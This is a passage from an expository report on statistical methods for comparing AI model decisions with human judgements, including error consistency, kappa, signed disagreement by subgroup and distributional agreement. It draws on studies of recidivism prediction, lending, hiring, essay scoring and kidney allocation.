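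In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) model one decider as copying the other's result, right or wrong, in some share of cases and being right or wrong independently in the rest. If the two are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share of copied cases. The crowd and COMPAS made mistakes together about as often as if one had copied the other for 31% of the defendants.

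The same calculation gives a rough figure for the language models. A model that was right 64% of the time and agreed with the crowd on 85% of defendants would have an error consistency of 0.67 with the crowd. If it agreed with COMPAS on 64% of defendants, its error consistency with COMPAS would be 0.21.

These figures don't show which kinds of defendants the crowd and COMPAS disagreed about. To find out, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, combined the predictions of Dressel and Farid's workers into a human risk score and examined which features determine whether human and algorithmic predictions agree.

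Error consistency and kappa can also differ widely. Suppose again that the officer and the model each approve 90% of files at random, and that 62.5% of applicants would repay. Each decider is right 60% of the time, and they agree on 82% of files. Their kappa is 0, as it should be for independent random decisions. But chance agreement computed from their accuracies is only 52%, so their error consistency is about 0.63. Both approve most of the applicants who would default, and these shared mistakes can be mistaken for similar judgements about the applicants. A high error consistency on yes-or-no decisions may therefore reflect only a common leaning towards yes or no, so researchers should report kappa alongside it.

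### What can go wrong with error consistency

A difference in accuracy between two deciders limits their error consistency, even if their mistakes overlap as much as possible. The accuracies in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) show how severe this limit can be. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They then asked the harder question of whether defendants in the same county would be rearrested for a violent crime. Only 11% of the defendants were.

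On the violent-crime question, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, and people were right 60% of the time without feedback after each case. Two deciders with these accuracies can agree on at most 71% of cases, and their error consistency can't exceed 0.31. The crowd and COMPAS also had an error consistency of 0.31 on the original question, but the maximum there was 0.96. The same score can therefore mean moderate overlap in one setting and the greatest possible overlap in another. Klein and colleagues prove that a decider who is always right has an error consistency of 0 with anyone who makes mistakes.

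Such differences in accuracy are common in criminal justice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decision making, reports that people's predictions are sometimes as accurate as those of algorithms and sometimes less accurate. Feedback also affects accuracy. Dressel and Farid told their workers after every case whether they had been right, and when Lin and colleagues did this for the violent-crime question, people's accuracy rose from 60% to 83%. Judges rarely get such feedback, so Dressel and Farid's experiment may not represent their decisions well.

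Klein and colleagues extend their copying model to unequal accuracies. If p is the share of cases in which the model copies the person, and the person's accuracy is b, then

error consistency = p × 2b(1 − b) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

When b is one half, chance agreement is also one half and the formula reduces to p, whatever the model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend test cases that people get right about half the time, although their practical advice is to aim for an accuracy of around 75% and no more than 90%. A 50% target works for images with 16 possible labels, where it is far better than guessing. In a yes-or-no task, guessing already gives 50% accuracy, so a bank could meet that target only by testing its officers on files they can judge no better than chance.

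Estimates of error consistency are also noisy. Klein and colleagues measure the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They randomly draw a new set of the same size from the original cases, allowing repeats, and recalculate error consistency. They do this many times and use the range of the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. In their simulations, this interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 cases, and they recommend using at least 1,000. For the crowd and COMPAS, the interval with 1,000 defendants runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.37.

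Finally, error consistency ignores which wrong answer each decider gave. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, imagine two systems with almost the same accuracy, one of which classifies bears as cats and the other as books. Error consistency treats these as the same mistake. Their alternative, *misclassification agreement*, computes kappa on the deciders' answers, using only the cases that both got wrong. They compare it to marking a multiple-choice exam, where two students who keep choosing the same wrong option probably share a misunderstanding.

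In tests on distorted images, Xu and colleagues found many pairs of deciders with high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, mostly where both did badly. Other pairs showed the reverse, so neither measure can replace the other.

Misclassification agreement is uninformative for yes-or-no decisions. Two deciders who are both wrong about a loan must have given the same wrong answer, so the measure equals 1 for any pair that wrongly approves some of the same loans and wrongly denies some of the same others. It becomes useful when there are more than two options. *Man and machine* describes a setting in which judges can release a defendant on a signature or require a small or large cash bond. If a signature would have been enough, a judge who requires a small bond and a model that recommends a large one are both wrong, but their errors have different consequences for the defendant.

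### Accurate image models that make different mistakes

Most of the evidence on error consistency comes from image recognition, where researchers know the right answers and can distort pictures until both people and models fail. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with convolutional neural networks, then the standard programs for recognising objects. On line drawings and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, error consistency between networks and people was close to zero. Error consistency was higher between networks than between people.

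Models have since become much more accurate. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested whether their remaining mistakes are the ones people make, using six unusual distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. They compared 58 models with 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers. The best models matched or beat the best human observers, but error consistency between models and people ranged only from 0 to 0.4, as it had for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that better performance now indicates less human-like vision. Some of the low values may have a simpler explanation, since on three of the distortions the best model was far more accurate than the best person, and a gap that large lowers the maximum possible error consistency.

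Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on silhouettes of objects. Of these, 34 were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of the 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were as consistent with people as people were with one another. Accuracy and error consistency ranked 37% of model pairs in opposite orders, so accuracy is a poor guide to which of two models is the one whose mistakes are more like people's.

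The silhouette test used only 80 images, so it is uncertain exactly which models belong in the top four. Klein and colleagues reanalysed an earlier comparison of 52 image models and confirmed that people were more consistent with one another than with the models, but they could not reliably distinguish any model from its neighbours in the ranking. Still, the results for the top four suggest that a model can be highly accurate and also make human-like mistakes.

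Other researchers have studied robustness instead of accuracy. Adversarially robust models are trained to keep their answers when someone makes tiny changes to an image to fool them. People are not fooled by such changes either, but robust models do not necessarily sort images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of four robust models confidently disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two models' labels. Each model matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on the images involving it. The majority choice of other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time.

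The models' average agreement with people had to be about 50%, because when two models give opposite answers and a person must pick one, exactly one model agrees with the person. The experiment could have shown that one of the four models was much closer to people than the others, but it did not. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. However, the images were chosen because they were difficult for robust models, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller.

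Difficulty also affects which models seem most human. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sort distorted images by how much they reduce people's accuracy. Convolutional networks made the more human-like mistakes at some levels of difficulty, and vision transformers, a newer design, did so at others. An average over easy and hard images would have hidden this difference. Models trained on images together with text were the most consistently human-like, although none was nearly as consistent with people as people are with one another.

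### From images to loans and bail

The arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no decision, so a more accurate lending model need not make the same mistakes as loan officers. The low error consistency found for images is a weaker guide to such decisions. The figure for language models and the crowd, roughly 0.67, is well above any in *LAION-C*. But the crowd's answer was the majority view of 20 workers, the models read the same facts as the workers, and only two answers were possible. Each of these could raise the figure, so the comparison does not prove that language models judge defendants in a more human way than image models recognise objects.

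Error consistency also requires a right answer for every case. An image of a bear has one, but a refused loan has no outcome to show whether the refusal was right, so a bank can compute error consistency only for the loans it approved. Kappa is uninformative on those loans because the officers said yes to all of them, and when one decider always gives the same answer, kappa is 0 whatever the other decides. To use kappa, the bank has to include the refused applications, which it can do because kappa doesn't require outcomes. No outcome settles a question such as whether illness excuses missed payments, so only the agreement rate and kappa can be used for it.

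Human-like mistakes are also less desirable in lending than in vision research. Vision scientists look for shared mistakes because two systems that work the same way should fail on the same images. A lending model that shares a loan officer's mistakes refuses the same creditworthy applicants, but if their mistakes differ, each can correct some of the other's. In Broward County, the crowd and COMPAS were both wrong about 185 of the 1,000 defendants. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right about the other 815, compared with 670 for the crowd alone.

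## Groups on which the model and humans disagree

An agreement rate is an average over everyone in a test, so a model can agree with a bank's loan officers about most applicants while treating one group of applicants much more harshly than the officers did.

### How an average can hide a group

Suppose a bank tests a model on 1,000 past applicants, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The groups might differ in religion, for example, or in country of birth. The model agrees with the officers on 92% of group A but only 62% of group B. Overall agreement is the average of the two rates, weighted by each group's share of the applicants:

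overall agreement = 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 62% = 89%

Group B is a tenth of the applicants, so its agreement rate has to fall by ten points to lower the overall rate by one point. An overall rate of 89% means 110 disagreements, which is more than the number of people in group B. From the overall rate alone, the bank couldn't rule out that the model had reversed every decision about group B.

The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the people in group B gained or lost. For that, the bank needs the *signed disagreement*, which gives the direction of the difference between model and human:

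signed disagreement = (cases only the model approves − cases only the officers approve) ÷ (cases in the group)

This is the average of m(x) − h(x) over the group, and it equals the model's approval rate minus the officers' approval rate. A negative number means that the model is harsher. Suppose the 110 disagreements fall out like this:

| Group | Only the model approves | Only the officers approve | Signed disagreement |
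|---|---|---|---|
| A (900 people) | 55 | 17 | +4.2 points |
| B (100 people) | 0 | 38 | −38 points |
| Everyone | 55 | 55 | 0 |

The model approves as many people as the officers did, so the bank's total lending looks the same, but 38 approvals have moved from group B to group A. Suppose the officers approved 600 people in group A and 60 in group B, and group B's approval rate was 90% of group A's. The model would approve 638 and 22, which lowers group B's approval rate to 31% of group A's.

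Signed disagreement can't replace the agreement rate. If the model had approved 19 people in group B whom the officers refused, and refused 19 whom they approved, the signed disagreement would be zero even though the model and the officers disagreed on 38 people.

Kappa needs the same care, because overall kappa is not an average of the groups' kappas. Suppose the officers and the model each approve 90% of one group and 10% of another group of the same size, choosing independently and at random within each group. They agree on 82% of the applicants in each group, which is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa within each group is 0. Across both groups, each approves half of the applicants, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. The model has learned only which group the officers prefer, but a reader who saw only the overall kappa could think it judges applicants much as the officers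 do.

Small groups also give uncertain results. With 100 people, an agreement rate of 62% has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100), or 4.9 points. The 95% margin is therefore about 9.5 points, compared with only 1.8 points for group A. A gap of 30 points between the groups is far too large to be chance, but a gap of five points could easily be. To bring group B's margin down to three points, the bank would need about 1,000 applicants from that group. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans*, which deals with automated scoring in education, recommends oversampling small groups for this reason.

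### Names and degrees in a hiring test

Records of past decisions also make it hard to tell what a model is responding to, because people in different groups differ in income, experience and much else. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the candidates.

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, examined how an LLM rates freelancers on Malt, the European freelance marketplace where they work. They built 10,800 profiles of software developers in France from every combination of attributes such as skills, experience, daily rate, reputation on the platform and degree. A first name signalled a European man, a European woman or an Arabic man. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model the marketplace uses, to rate the chance of hiring on a ten-point scale.

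On average, a woman's name changed the score by only 0.002 points and an Arabic name by 0.001, and neither effect was statistically significant. Having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered the score by 0.06 points, while too little experience lowered it by 2.25 and having no history on the platform lowered it by 1.2.

But as with the bank's total lending, an average near zero can come from effects that cancel out. An Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026 points when everything else in the profile was ideal. The penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for Arabic names, while the penalty for having no platform history was 0.068 points larger. An inexperienced candidate with an Arabic name therefore scored about 0.045 points above an otherwise identical European man, and a newcomer to the platform with an Arabic name scored about 0.094 points below one.

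The model also penalised women less for lacking experience or a master's degree, but more for coming from a different industry or charging less than the client offered. Candidates with a bachelor's degree lost nearly 0.10 points when everything else was ideal, but less if they were also inexperienced. This loss was 0.011 points larger for candidates with Arabic names and 0.014 points smaller for women.

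Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies fundamentally different criteria to different groups. The effects are real for this model but very small. Scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so even the 0.094-point penalty is about 7% of that. It would change a yes-or-no decision only for candidates very near the cut-off. It could matter more when a client compares many similar candidates. In a preliminary test where the model ranked profiles side by side, gender, ethnicity and education had more influence than they did on individual scores.

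The experiment included no human recruiters, so it can't measure signed disagreement. A model that ignores names does not necessarily agree with people. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known American field experiment in which identical résumés drew 50% more callbacks with white-sounding names than with African American ones. A model that gave names no weight would treat Black applicants better than those employers did, and this disagreement would count in the model's favour.

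Hoffmann and colleagues explain how to add human judgements for comparison. Recruiters would rate the same invented profiles, knowing that the real candidates later recommended to them would depend on their ratings, which would give them a reason to answer honestly.

### Trust in borrowers and babysitters

Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, compared models and people on five scenarios in which trust matters: judging a senior manager, lending to a friend who is starting a business, donating to a friend's charity, joining a guided trip and leaving a child with a babysitter. They varied the described person's competence, benevolence and integrity (each high or low), gender, age (20, 40 or 60) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim), which produced 144 versions of each scenario. Five models answered each version 12 times, for a total of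 43,200 simulated decisions. About 1,000 people, roughly 200 per scenario, each answered one version.

The demographic effects were largest in decisions about money. In the loan scenario, the models and people named an exact amount, and Lerman and Dover estimated how much each attribute added to it. Amounts in brackets are not statistically significant.

| | Man, not woman | Aged 60, not 20 | Jewish, not Christian | Muslim, not Christian |
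|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +$5,415 | +$23,155 | (+$3,017) | −$6,156 |
| GPT-4o mini | +$2,676 | +$16,626 | +$1,749 | −$4,955 |
| o3-mini | +$7,302 | +$34,683 | +$13,860 | (−$554) |
| Gemini 2 Flash | +$1,912 | +$10,788 | +$2,619 | (−$275) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +$7,684 | +$14,517 | +$13,094 | (+$925) |
| People | (−$4,270) | (−$4,174) | (+$4,518) | (+$3,746) |

All five models would lend more to men and much more to older borrowers. GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini would also lend Muslims about $5,000 to $6,000 less than Christians, while the other three show no clear difference. The preference for older borrowers may be partly reasonable, since a 60-year-old has had more time to learn a trade, but no similar reason justifies differences by gender or religion.

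These figures may understate the bias because Lerman and Dover held constant each model's ratings of the borrower's competence, benevolence and integrity. If a model rated women as less competent and lent them less for that reason, the difference would count as an effect of competence, not gender.

Lerman and Dover conclude that the models' demographic biases are stronger and more systematic than people's. The evidence is good for "more systematic" but weaker for "stronger". None of the human effects in the loan scenario was significant, but only 201 people took part, compared with more than 1,700 answers from each model. Several of the human estimates are as large as the models'. For instance, people's estimated preference for Jewish over Christian borrowers is bigger than that of three of the models. The human sample is too small to show whether these preferences are real or due to chance.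 Strong but opposite prejudices among people would also cancel out in the average, whereas a model's repeated answers tend to lean the same way.

The results also varied from task to task. In the donation scenario, o3-mini would give a 60-year-old about $1,700 more than a 20-year-old, and GPT-5 about $100 more. Gemini 2 Flash would join a trip for 18 fewer days if the guide was 60, but the guide's age had no significant effect on GPT-5's decisions. Demographics had little effect in the babysitter scenario and almost none in judgements of managers. A bank therefore can't infer how a model will treat a group of borrowers from how it treats the same group in another task, or from how a different model treats them.

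### What essay scoring has learned

Researchers have been comparing machine and human judgements by group for longer in essay scoring than in any other field. Machines have scored essays since the 1960s, and the scores can affect university admission. Essays get a score rather than a yes or no, so signed disagreement becomes the difference between the average machine score and the average human score.

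The American testing organisation ETS used a program called e-rater, which scores an essay from measured features such as grammatical errors and vocabulary. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) compared its scores with human raters' scores on the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. The averages were almost identical for most groups, but e-rater scored essays from mainland China much higher than people did. It did not do this for essays from Taiwan, so the writers' native language was an unlikely explanation.

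ETS used e-rater only to check the human score on this part of the GRE. If the two scores were too far apart, another person read the essay. According to *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018), this stopped the group differences from affecting test-takers' results.

Testing organisations also set limits on how far machine and human scores may differ. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe three limits in common use, which ETS researchers proposed in 2012:

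- Quadratic weighted kappa, or the correlation between machine and human scores, should be at least 0.70. This version of kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.
- Kappa between machine and human should be less than 0.10 below kappa between two humans.
- The average machine and human scores should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

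In *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*, Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026) set a stricter limit of 0.1 standard deviations on the difference between the average machine and human scores within each racial or ethnic group. Before comparing the averages, they rescale the full set of machine scores and the full set of human scores separately, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Otherwise, a machine that merely used a narrower range of scores than people do would look biased against any group of strong writers.

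On the common scale, the differences for all the groups must cancel out when weighted by group size. The measure therefore shows only whether a machine favours one group over another. A machine that marked every essay a full point too low would meet the group limit but not the overall one, so both limits are needed.

### GPT-4o and Asian American students

In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, ETS researchers Johnson and Zhang (2024) tested whether a general-purpose language model met such standards when given no scored examples. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, described an unpublished report on their work with GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models. GPT-4o scored 13,121 school essays from 1 to 6, using the same guide as the human raters. Neither the model nor the raters had information about the students' race.

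GPT-4o gave the essays an average score of 2.8, while people gave them 3.7. It scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than people did (3.2 versus 4.3), and white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower. Scores on other essays from the same collection have a standard deviation of about one point. If that is also true here, the overall difference is roughly six times the usual limit, and the extra penalty for Asian American students is about twice the limit for groups.

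The extra penalty might come from GPT-4o's narrow range of scores. GPT-4o gave the top score to only three essays, while people gave it to 732. Asian American students had the highest average scores. Suppose GPT-4o's score rose by only two-thirds of a point for every extra point from the human raters. A group whose human average was 0.6 points above everyone else's would then lose an extra 0.2 points, which is about what happened. But the narrow range should also have made the gap between human and GPT-4o scores smaller for groups with below-average scores. In other essays from the collection, Black students averaged about half a point less than white students, yet here the gap between human and GPT-4o scores was about the same for both groups. The narrow range is therefore probably not the whole explanation, and Johnson and Zhang told Hechinger that they did not know the cause.

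Hechinger reports the opposite error in a scoring system built on BERT, an earlier language model, which gave Asian American students higher scores than people did on a reading test. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) found that a traditional scoring system and language models both departed from human scores for students still learning English, and that the traditional system had larger gaps overall. A developer who replaces one scoring system with another therefore has to compare its scores with human scores for each group again.

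Overall agreement can't replace it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies and found generally moderate to good agreement, but that overall result doesn't rule out either kind of error.

ETS has since tried to reduce group differences by adding artificial essays to the training data. In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) trained a small language model on 10,875 student essays, nearly half by white students. Its scores were higher than human scores for every group, by 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations. They then had GPT-4 and GPT-4o imitate essays by students from the smaller groups and added the results to the training data. In all four versions, the difference from human scores fell to 0.09 standard deviations or less for every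 group.

Badola and colleagues describe this as reducing bias, but the groups hardly differed to begin with. The difference also shrank for white students, for whom the researchers had added no essays. The artificial essays seem mainly to have corrected a general leniency.

The group limit is also hard to apply when groups are small. Zhang and colleagues tested their scoring models on seven essay topics, with only 15 to 43 Asian or Pacific Islander students per topic. If machine and human scores have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between a student's two standardised scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or 0.63. With 43 students, the 95% margin of error for the group's average difference is about 0.19, nearly twice the limit. With 15 students it is 0.32, and an unbiased machine would exceed the limit about half the time. The group would need around 150 students to bring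 the margin down to 0.1.

### Looking for groups that nobody named

A model's accuracy can be compared across groups only when the data shows who belongs to each group. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* (2026) proposes that a machine's scores should be accurate enough for every relevant group, about equally accurate across groups, and neither too high nor too low on average for any of them. But its dataset has no demographic information, so the paper could not make the usual comparison between demographic groups.

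A model may also disagree with humans about people who do not form a familiar demographic group. Suppose officers often forgive missed payments when a note in the file mentions an illness, and the model never does. Applicants with such notes, including the woman who wanted a van, are then a group on which the model and officers disagree, although no list of protected groups includes them.

One way to find groups on which a model and humans disagree is to combine attributes. Anzenberg and colleagues had language models rate about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, with names and other personal details removed. They then divided the least-selected group's selection rate by the most-selected group's. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. GPT-4.1's ratio was 0.87 for gender, 0.72 for race and 0.60 for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic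 women. These ratios compare groups under one model, so they don't show whether human recruiters would have selected the groups more evenly. Anzenberg and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing hiring model, which did best in their test.

The lower ratio for combined groups is unsurprising in itself. A group's selection rate lies between the lowest and highest rates of its parts, so if every candidate has a recorded race and gender, splitting the groups can lower the ratio but never raise it. Smaller groups also have noisier rates, which tends to widen the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

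The bank can also use individual disagreements to find groups it didn't suspect beforehand. It gives each past case the value m(x) − h(x), which is +1 if only the model approves, −1 if only the officer approves, and 0 if they agree. It then fits a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the cases on whichever fact best separates high values from low ones. One branch might contain applicants with missed payments and a note about illness, whose average value is −0.5.

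If the bank searches through enough groups, it will find some apparent differences by chance. Ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant give 45 pairs of facts, each with four combinations of answers, which makes 180 groups. Even if the model treats all of these groups alike, the bank should expect about nine false positives when it tests each at the usual 5% level.

The bank can demand stronger evidence by dividing the 5% by 180. For a group like B, this widens the margin from 9.5 points to almost 18. Group B's 30-point gap would still exceed the margin, but a real gap of 15 points would not.

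Alternatively, the bank can search for groups in half its cases and test only the few most suspicious ones in the other half. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of a gap's size, because when a group is picked out for its large gap, some of that gap is probably due to luck. But the test then has a smaller sample. With only 50 people from group B, the margin is about 13 points.

### Whether the model or the human is at fault

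Group B's signed disagreement of −38 points is the difference between the model's approval rate and the officers'. The model may be too harsh on group B, or the officers may have been too lenient.

The bank doesn't know whether refused applicants would have repaid, so it can check only the 38 people in group B whom the officers approved and the model would refuse. The model was probably too harsh if 36 of them repaid, while the officers were probably too lenient if half of them defaulted. The bank can therefore use its records to check whether the model is unfairly harsh on group B, but not whether it is unfairly generous to the 55 people in group A whom only the model would approve.

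Essays have no later outcome of this kind, so someone has to read them again. Ramineni and Williamson combined statistical analysis with human review to ask whether the group differences on the GRE came from faults in e-rater, in human scoring or in both. Human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, while e-rater added up weighted features. For example, a person might give a low score to any essay that ignores the question, however well written, while a program like e-rater would still reward the good grammar. This fits an explanation that Hechinger gives for e-rater's high scores for some Asian students on another ETS test. The students may have memorised well-structured paragraphs that people could easily see were off topic, in which case the human scores were better.

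In other cases the human decisions may be wrong. A model that copies loan officers who refuse creditworthy applicants from one neighbourhood has a signed disagreement of zero there, even though it repeats their mistake. But unequal human scores do not prove that the raters were biased. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* points out that racial gaps in human essay scores may partly reflect real disparities between students.

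A large gap can appear even when the model has learned the officers' views perfectly. Suppose the officers approved 38 of the 100 people in group B, and all 100 files were borderline, with a 38% chance that any given officer would approve them. A model that always gives the officers' more common answer would refuse all 100 people a loan. It would agree with the officers 62% of the time, which is the human ceiling for these files.

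## Cases on which people disagree with one another

A model that refuses all 100 people in group B gives the officers' most common answer each time but makes none of their 38 approvals. It matches human judgement if the standard is the majority's answer, but not if the standard is the whole spread of answers.

### Matching the majority and matching the distribution

Six of ten officers approve the loan for the van. Suppose the bank gives the same file 100 times to a model that chooses its words with some randomness, and the model approves the loan every time.

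*Majority agreement* is the share of cases on which the model's most common answer is also the people's most common answer. On the van, the model matches. *Distributional agreement* is how closely the model's answers are divided in the same proportions as people's. For a yes-or-no decision, it can be measured by a gap:

distributional gap = |share of people who say yes − share of the model's answers that are yes|

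On the van, the gap is |0.6 − 1|, or 40 percentage points. A gap of zero means perfect distributional agreement. If there are more than two possible answers, researchers add the gaps for all the answers and halve the total. The result, called the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

The two measures can rank models differently, and neither is the same as the agreement rate with individual officers:

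| Model approves the van | Matches the majority | Distributional gap | Agreement with a random officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | Yes | 40 points | 60% |
| 60% of the time | Yes | 0 points | 52% |
| 45% of the time | No | 15 points | 49% |

The model that reproduces the officers' split agrees with individual officers less often than the model that always approves. Only a model that always gives the more common answer can reach the human ceiling, so a developer who maximizes the agreement rate is training the model to hide disagreement. Majority agreement also hides disagreement because, as *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out, a 60–40 split and a 90–10 split have the same top answer.

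A distributional gap is also hard to interpret without a human baseline. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a total variation distance of 0.49 between a group of models and the human annotators, only slightly more than the 0.45 between two sets of human labels.

A single officer who saw the same file 100 times might also give the same answer every time, so one might object that comparing one model with many people is unfair. *Who Gets the Kidney?* replies that companies use one model to answer the same kind of question repeatedly, so its answers should be compared with those of the whole population. This is a good reply if a bank wants to replace all its officers with one model, but it doesn't show that the model is more consistent than any particular officer.

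### What counts as reasonable

The law often requires people to behave "reasonably" without giving a number. A landlord must give reasonable notice before entering a flat, for example, and a jury may have to decide whether six hours was enough. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people about 25 such quantities. About half gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal amount. The researchers also asked 26 language models from 2024 and 2025 for the reasonable amount, 20 times per question, with instructions not to explain their reasoning.

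After removing extreme answers, they compared the models with the people who had given reasonable amounts, using three statistical tests:

| Test | What it compares | Questions with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Brown–Forsythe | How far answers lie from the median | 20 of 25 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | The largest gap between the shares of people and models answering below any given number | 23 of 25 |
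| Brunner–Munzel | How often a random model answer is higher than a random human one | 19 of 25 |

Model and human answers differed by a statistically significant amount on all three tests for sixteen questions. But with about 500 model answers and over 200 human answers per question, even a small difference can be significant, so the size of the differences matters more. Typical answers were often close. For example, the median person thought a traffic stop should take 12 minutes, and the median model answer was 15. A random model answer was higher than a random human answer more than 80% or less than 20% of the time on only four questions.

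The models and people differed more in the spread of their answers. Most models said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice. At least half of the models' answers priced a demonstration permit at exactly $50, while half of the people's answers were at least $75 from the human median. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

In one exception, the median person would let the government detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, but the median model answer was 90 days. Patel and colleagues write that no typical model answer was "wildly divergent" from the human one, which is hard to reconcile with this ninefold difference. The models' answers to this question also varied more than people's, as did their answers about lawyers' fees and a few other quantities.

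Some of these numbers may come from the law. A US statute generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. The models may have been repeating rules that most of the people didn't know.

Patel and colleagues suggest instead that the models are biased towards governments and corporations. The models allowed 12 weeks before a criminal trial (people allowed 6) and set car makers' spending on extra safety features at 5% of profits (people set it at 15%). The researchers did not design their questions to test for this bias, and they call for further work with questions that test for it.

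They also compared the models with different groups of respondents. They treated each group's answers to the 25 questions as a list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity between lists, which is 1 when two lists have the same pattern. The models were slightly closer to some groups than to others:

| Closer group | Similarity | Other group | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.702 | Women | 0.695 |
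| White | 0.702 | Non-white | 0.686 |
| Aged 45 or over | 0.706 | Aged 18 to 44 | 0.691 |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 0.706 | Less education | 0.687 |

The differences are modest, at 0.10 to 0.25 standard deviations, but their direction was the same for every family of models. They are statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the test used thousands of simulated respondents, assembled by drawing answers at random from the real ones. Simulating more respondents makes any difference look more certain without adding any real ones. Only about a quarter of the real respondents were non-white. Still, the differences are between groups of judges rather than groups of applicants, so a model could treat all applicants equally and yet apply the standards of older white men.

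### Who should get the kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, researchers asked models to choose which of two patients should receive a transplant. They compared the answers of up to nine models, which are now well behind the best, with those of members of the public who had faced the same choices in earlier experiments.

One set of 14 choices described the patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependants. People chose against the majority 17.3% of the time, but the models chose the less common answer only 0.2 to 6.2% of the time. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, most models made the same choice as most people. The models often disagreed with most people when the patients differed only in number of dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, favoured the patient with fewer dependants.

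Another experiment combined age, drinking and general health into eight patient profiles and compared every pair. People generally prioritised age over drinking, but many models did the reverse. Some models also decided by a single attribute. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of health or drinking, while people sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

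The researchers then separated easy cases from controversial ones. When one patient was better on every attribute, over 90% of people typically chose that patient, and the models did too. When attributes conflicted and people disagreed, most models often disagreed with the majority. The models' narrower spread of answers can't explain these differences, because the models consistently favored the patient most people didn't choose.

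*Who Gets the Kidney?* also offered a coin flip as a third option. People used it regularly, but the models rarely did, even when it was reworded as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, suggests that people may be reluctant to accept responsibility for the choice. If so, models should not always copy their indecision. But a coin flip is also a fair way to choose between two equally strong claims, and a model that never uses one gives the false impression that one claim was stronger.

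### From consensus to an even split

The kidney experiments compare easy cases with controversial ones. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* covers the range in between, although its cases are requests for personal advice rather than consequential judgements. The researchers turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Ten people chose an action for each dilemma, and 25 models gave 20 responses each. The models had to recommend one action.

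When people split evenly, many models had a distributional gap close to 50 points, the largest possible. On average, over 91% of a model's repeated responses recommended the same action. When the researchers took one response from each of ten models from different families, at least 83% recommended the same action on average. If each response had been chosen by coin flip, the larger side would have averaged about 62%. A person who gets advice from one model is therefore unlikely to hear the other side by asking another.

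The models did better when people agreed, but not as well as in the easy kidney cases. When 80 to 90% of people chose the same action, even the strongest models chose it only a little over 80% of the time, and small models often did barely better than chance. In one dilemma, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland was about to end, and the would-be traveller had not yet checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people asked said to wait, but Grok 4 said to book.

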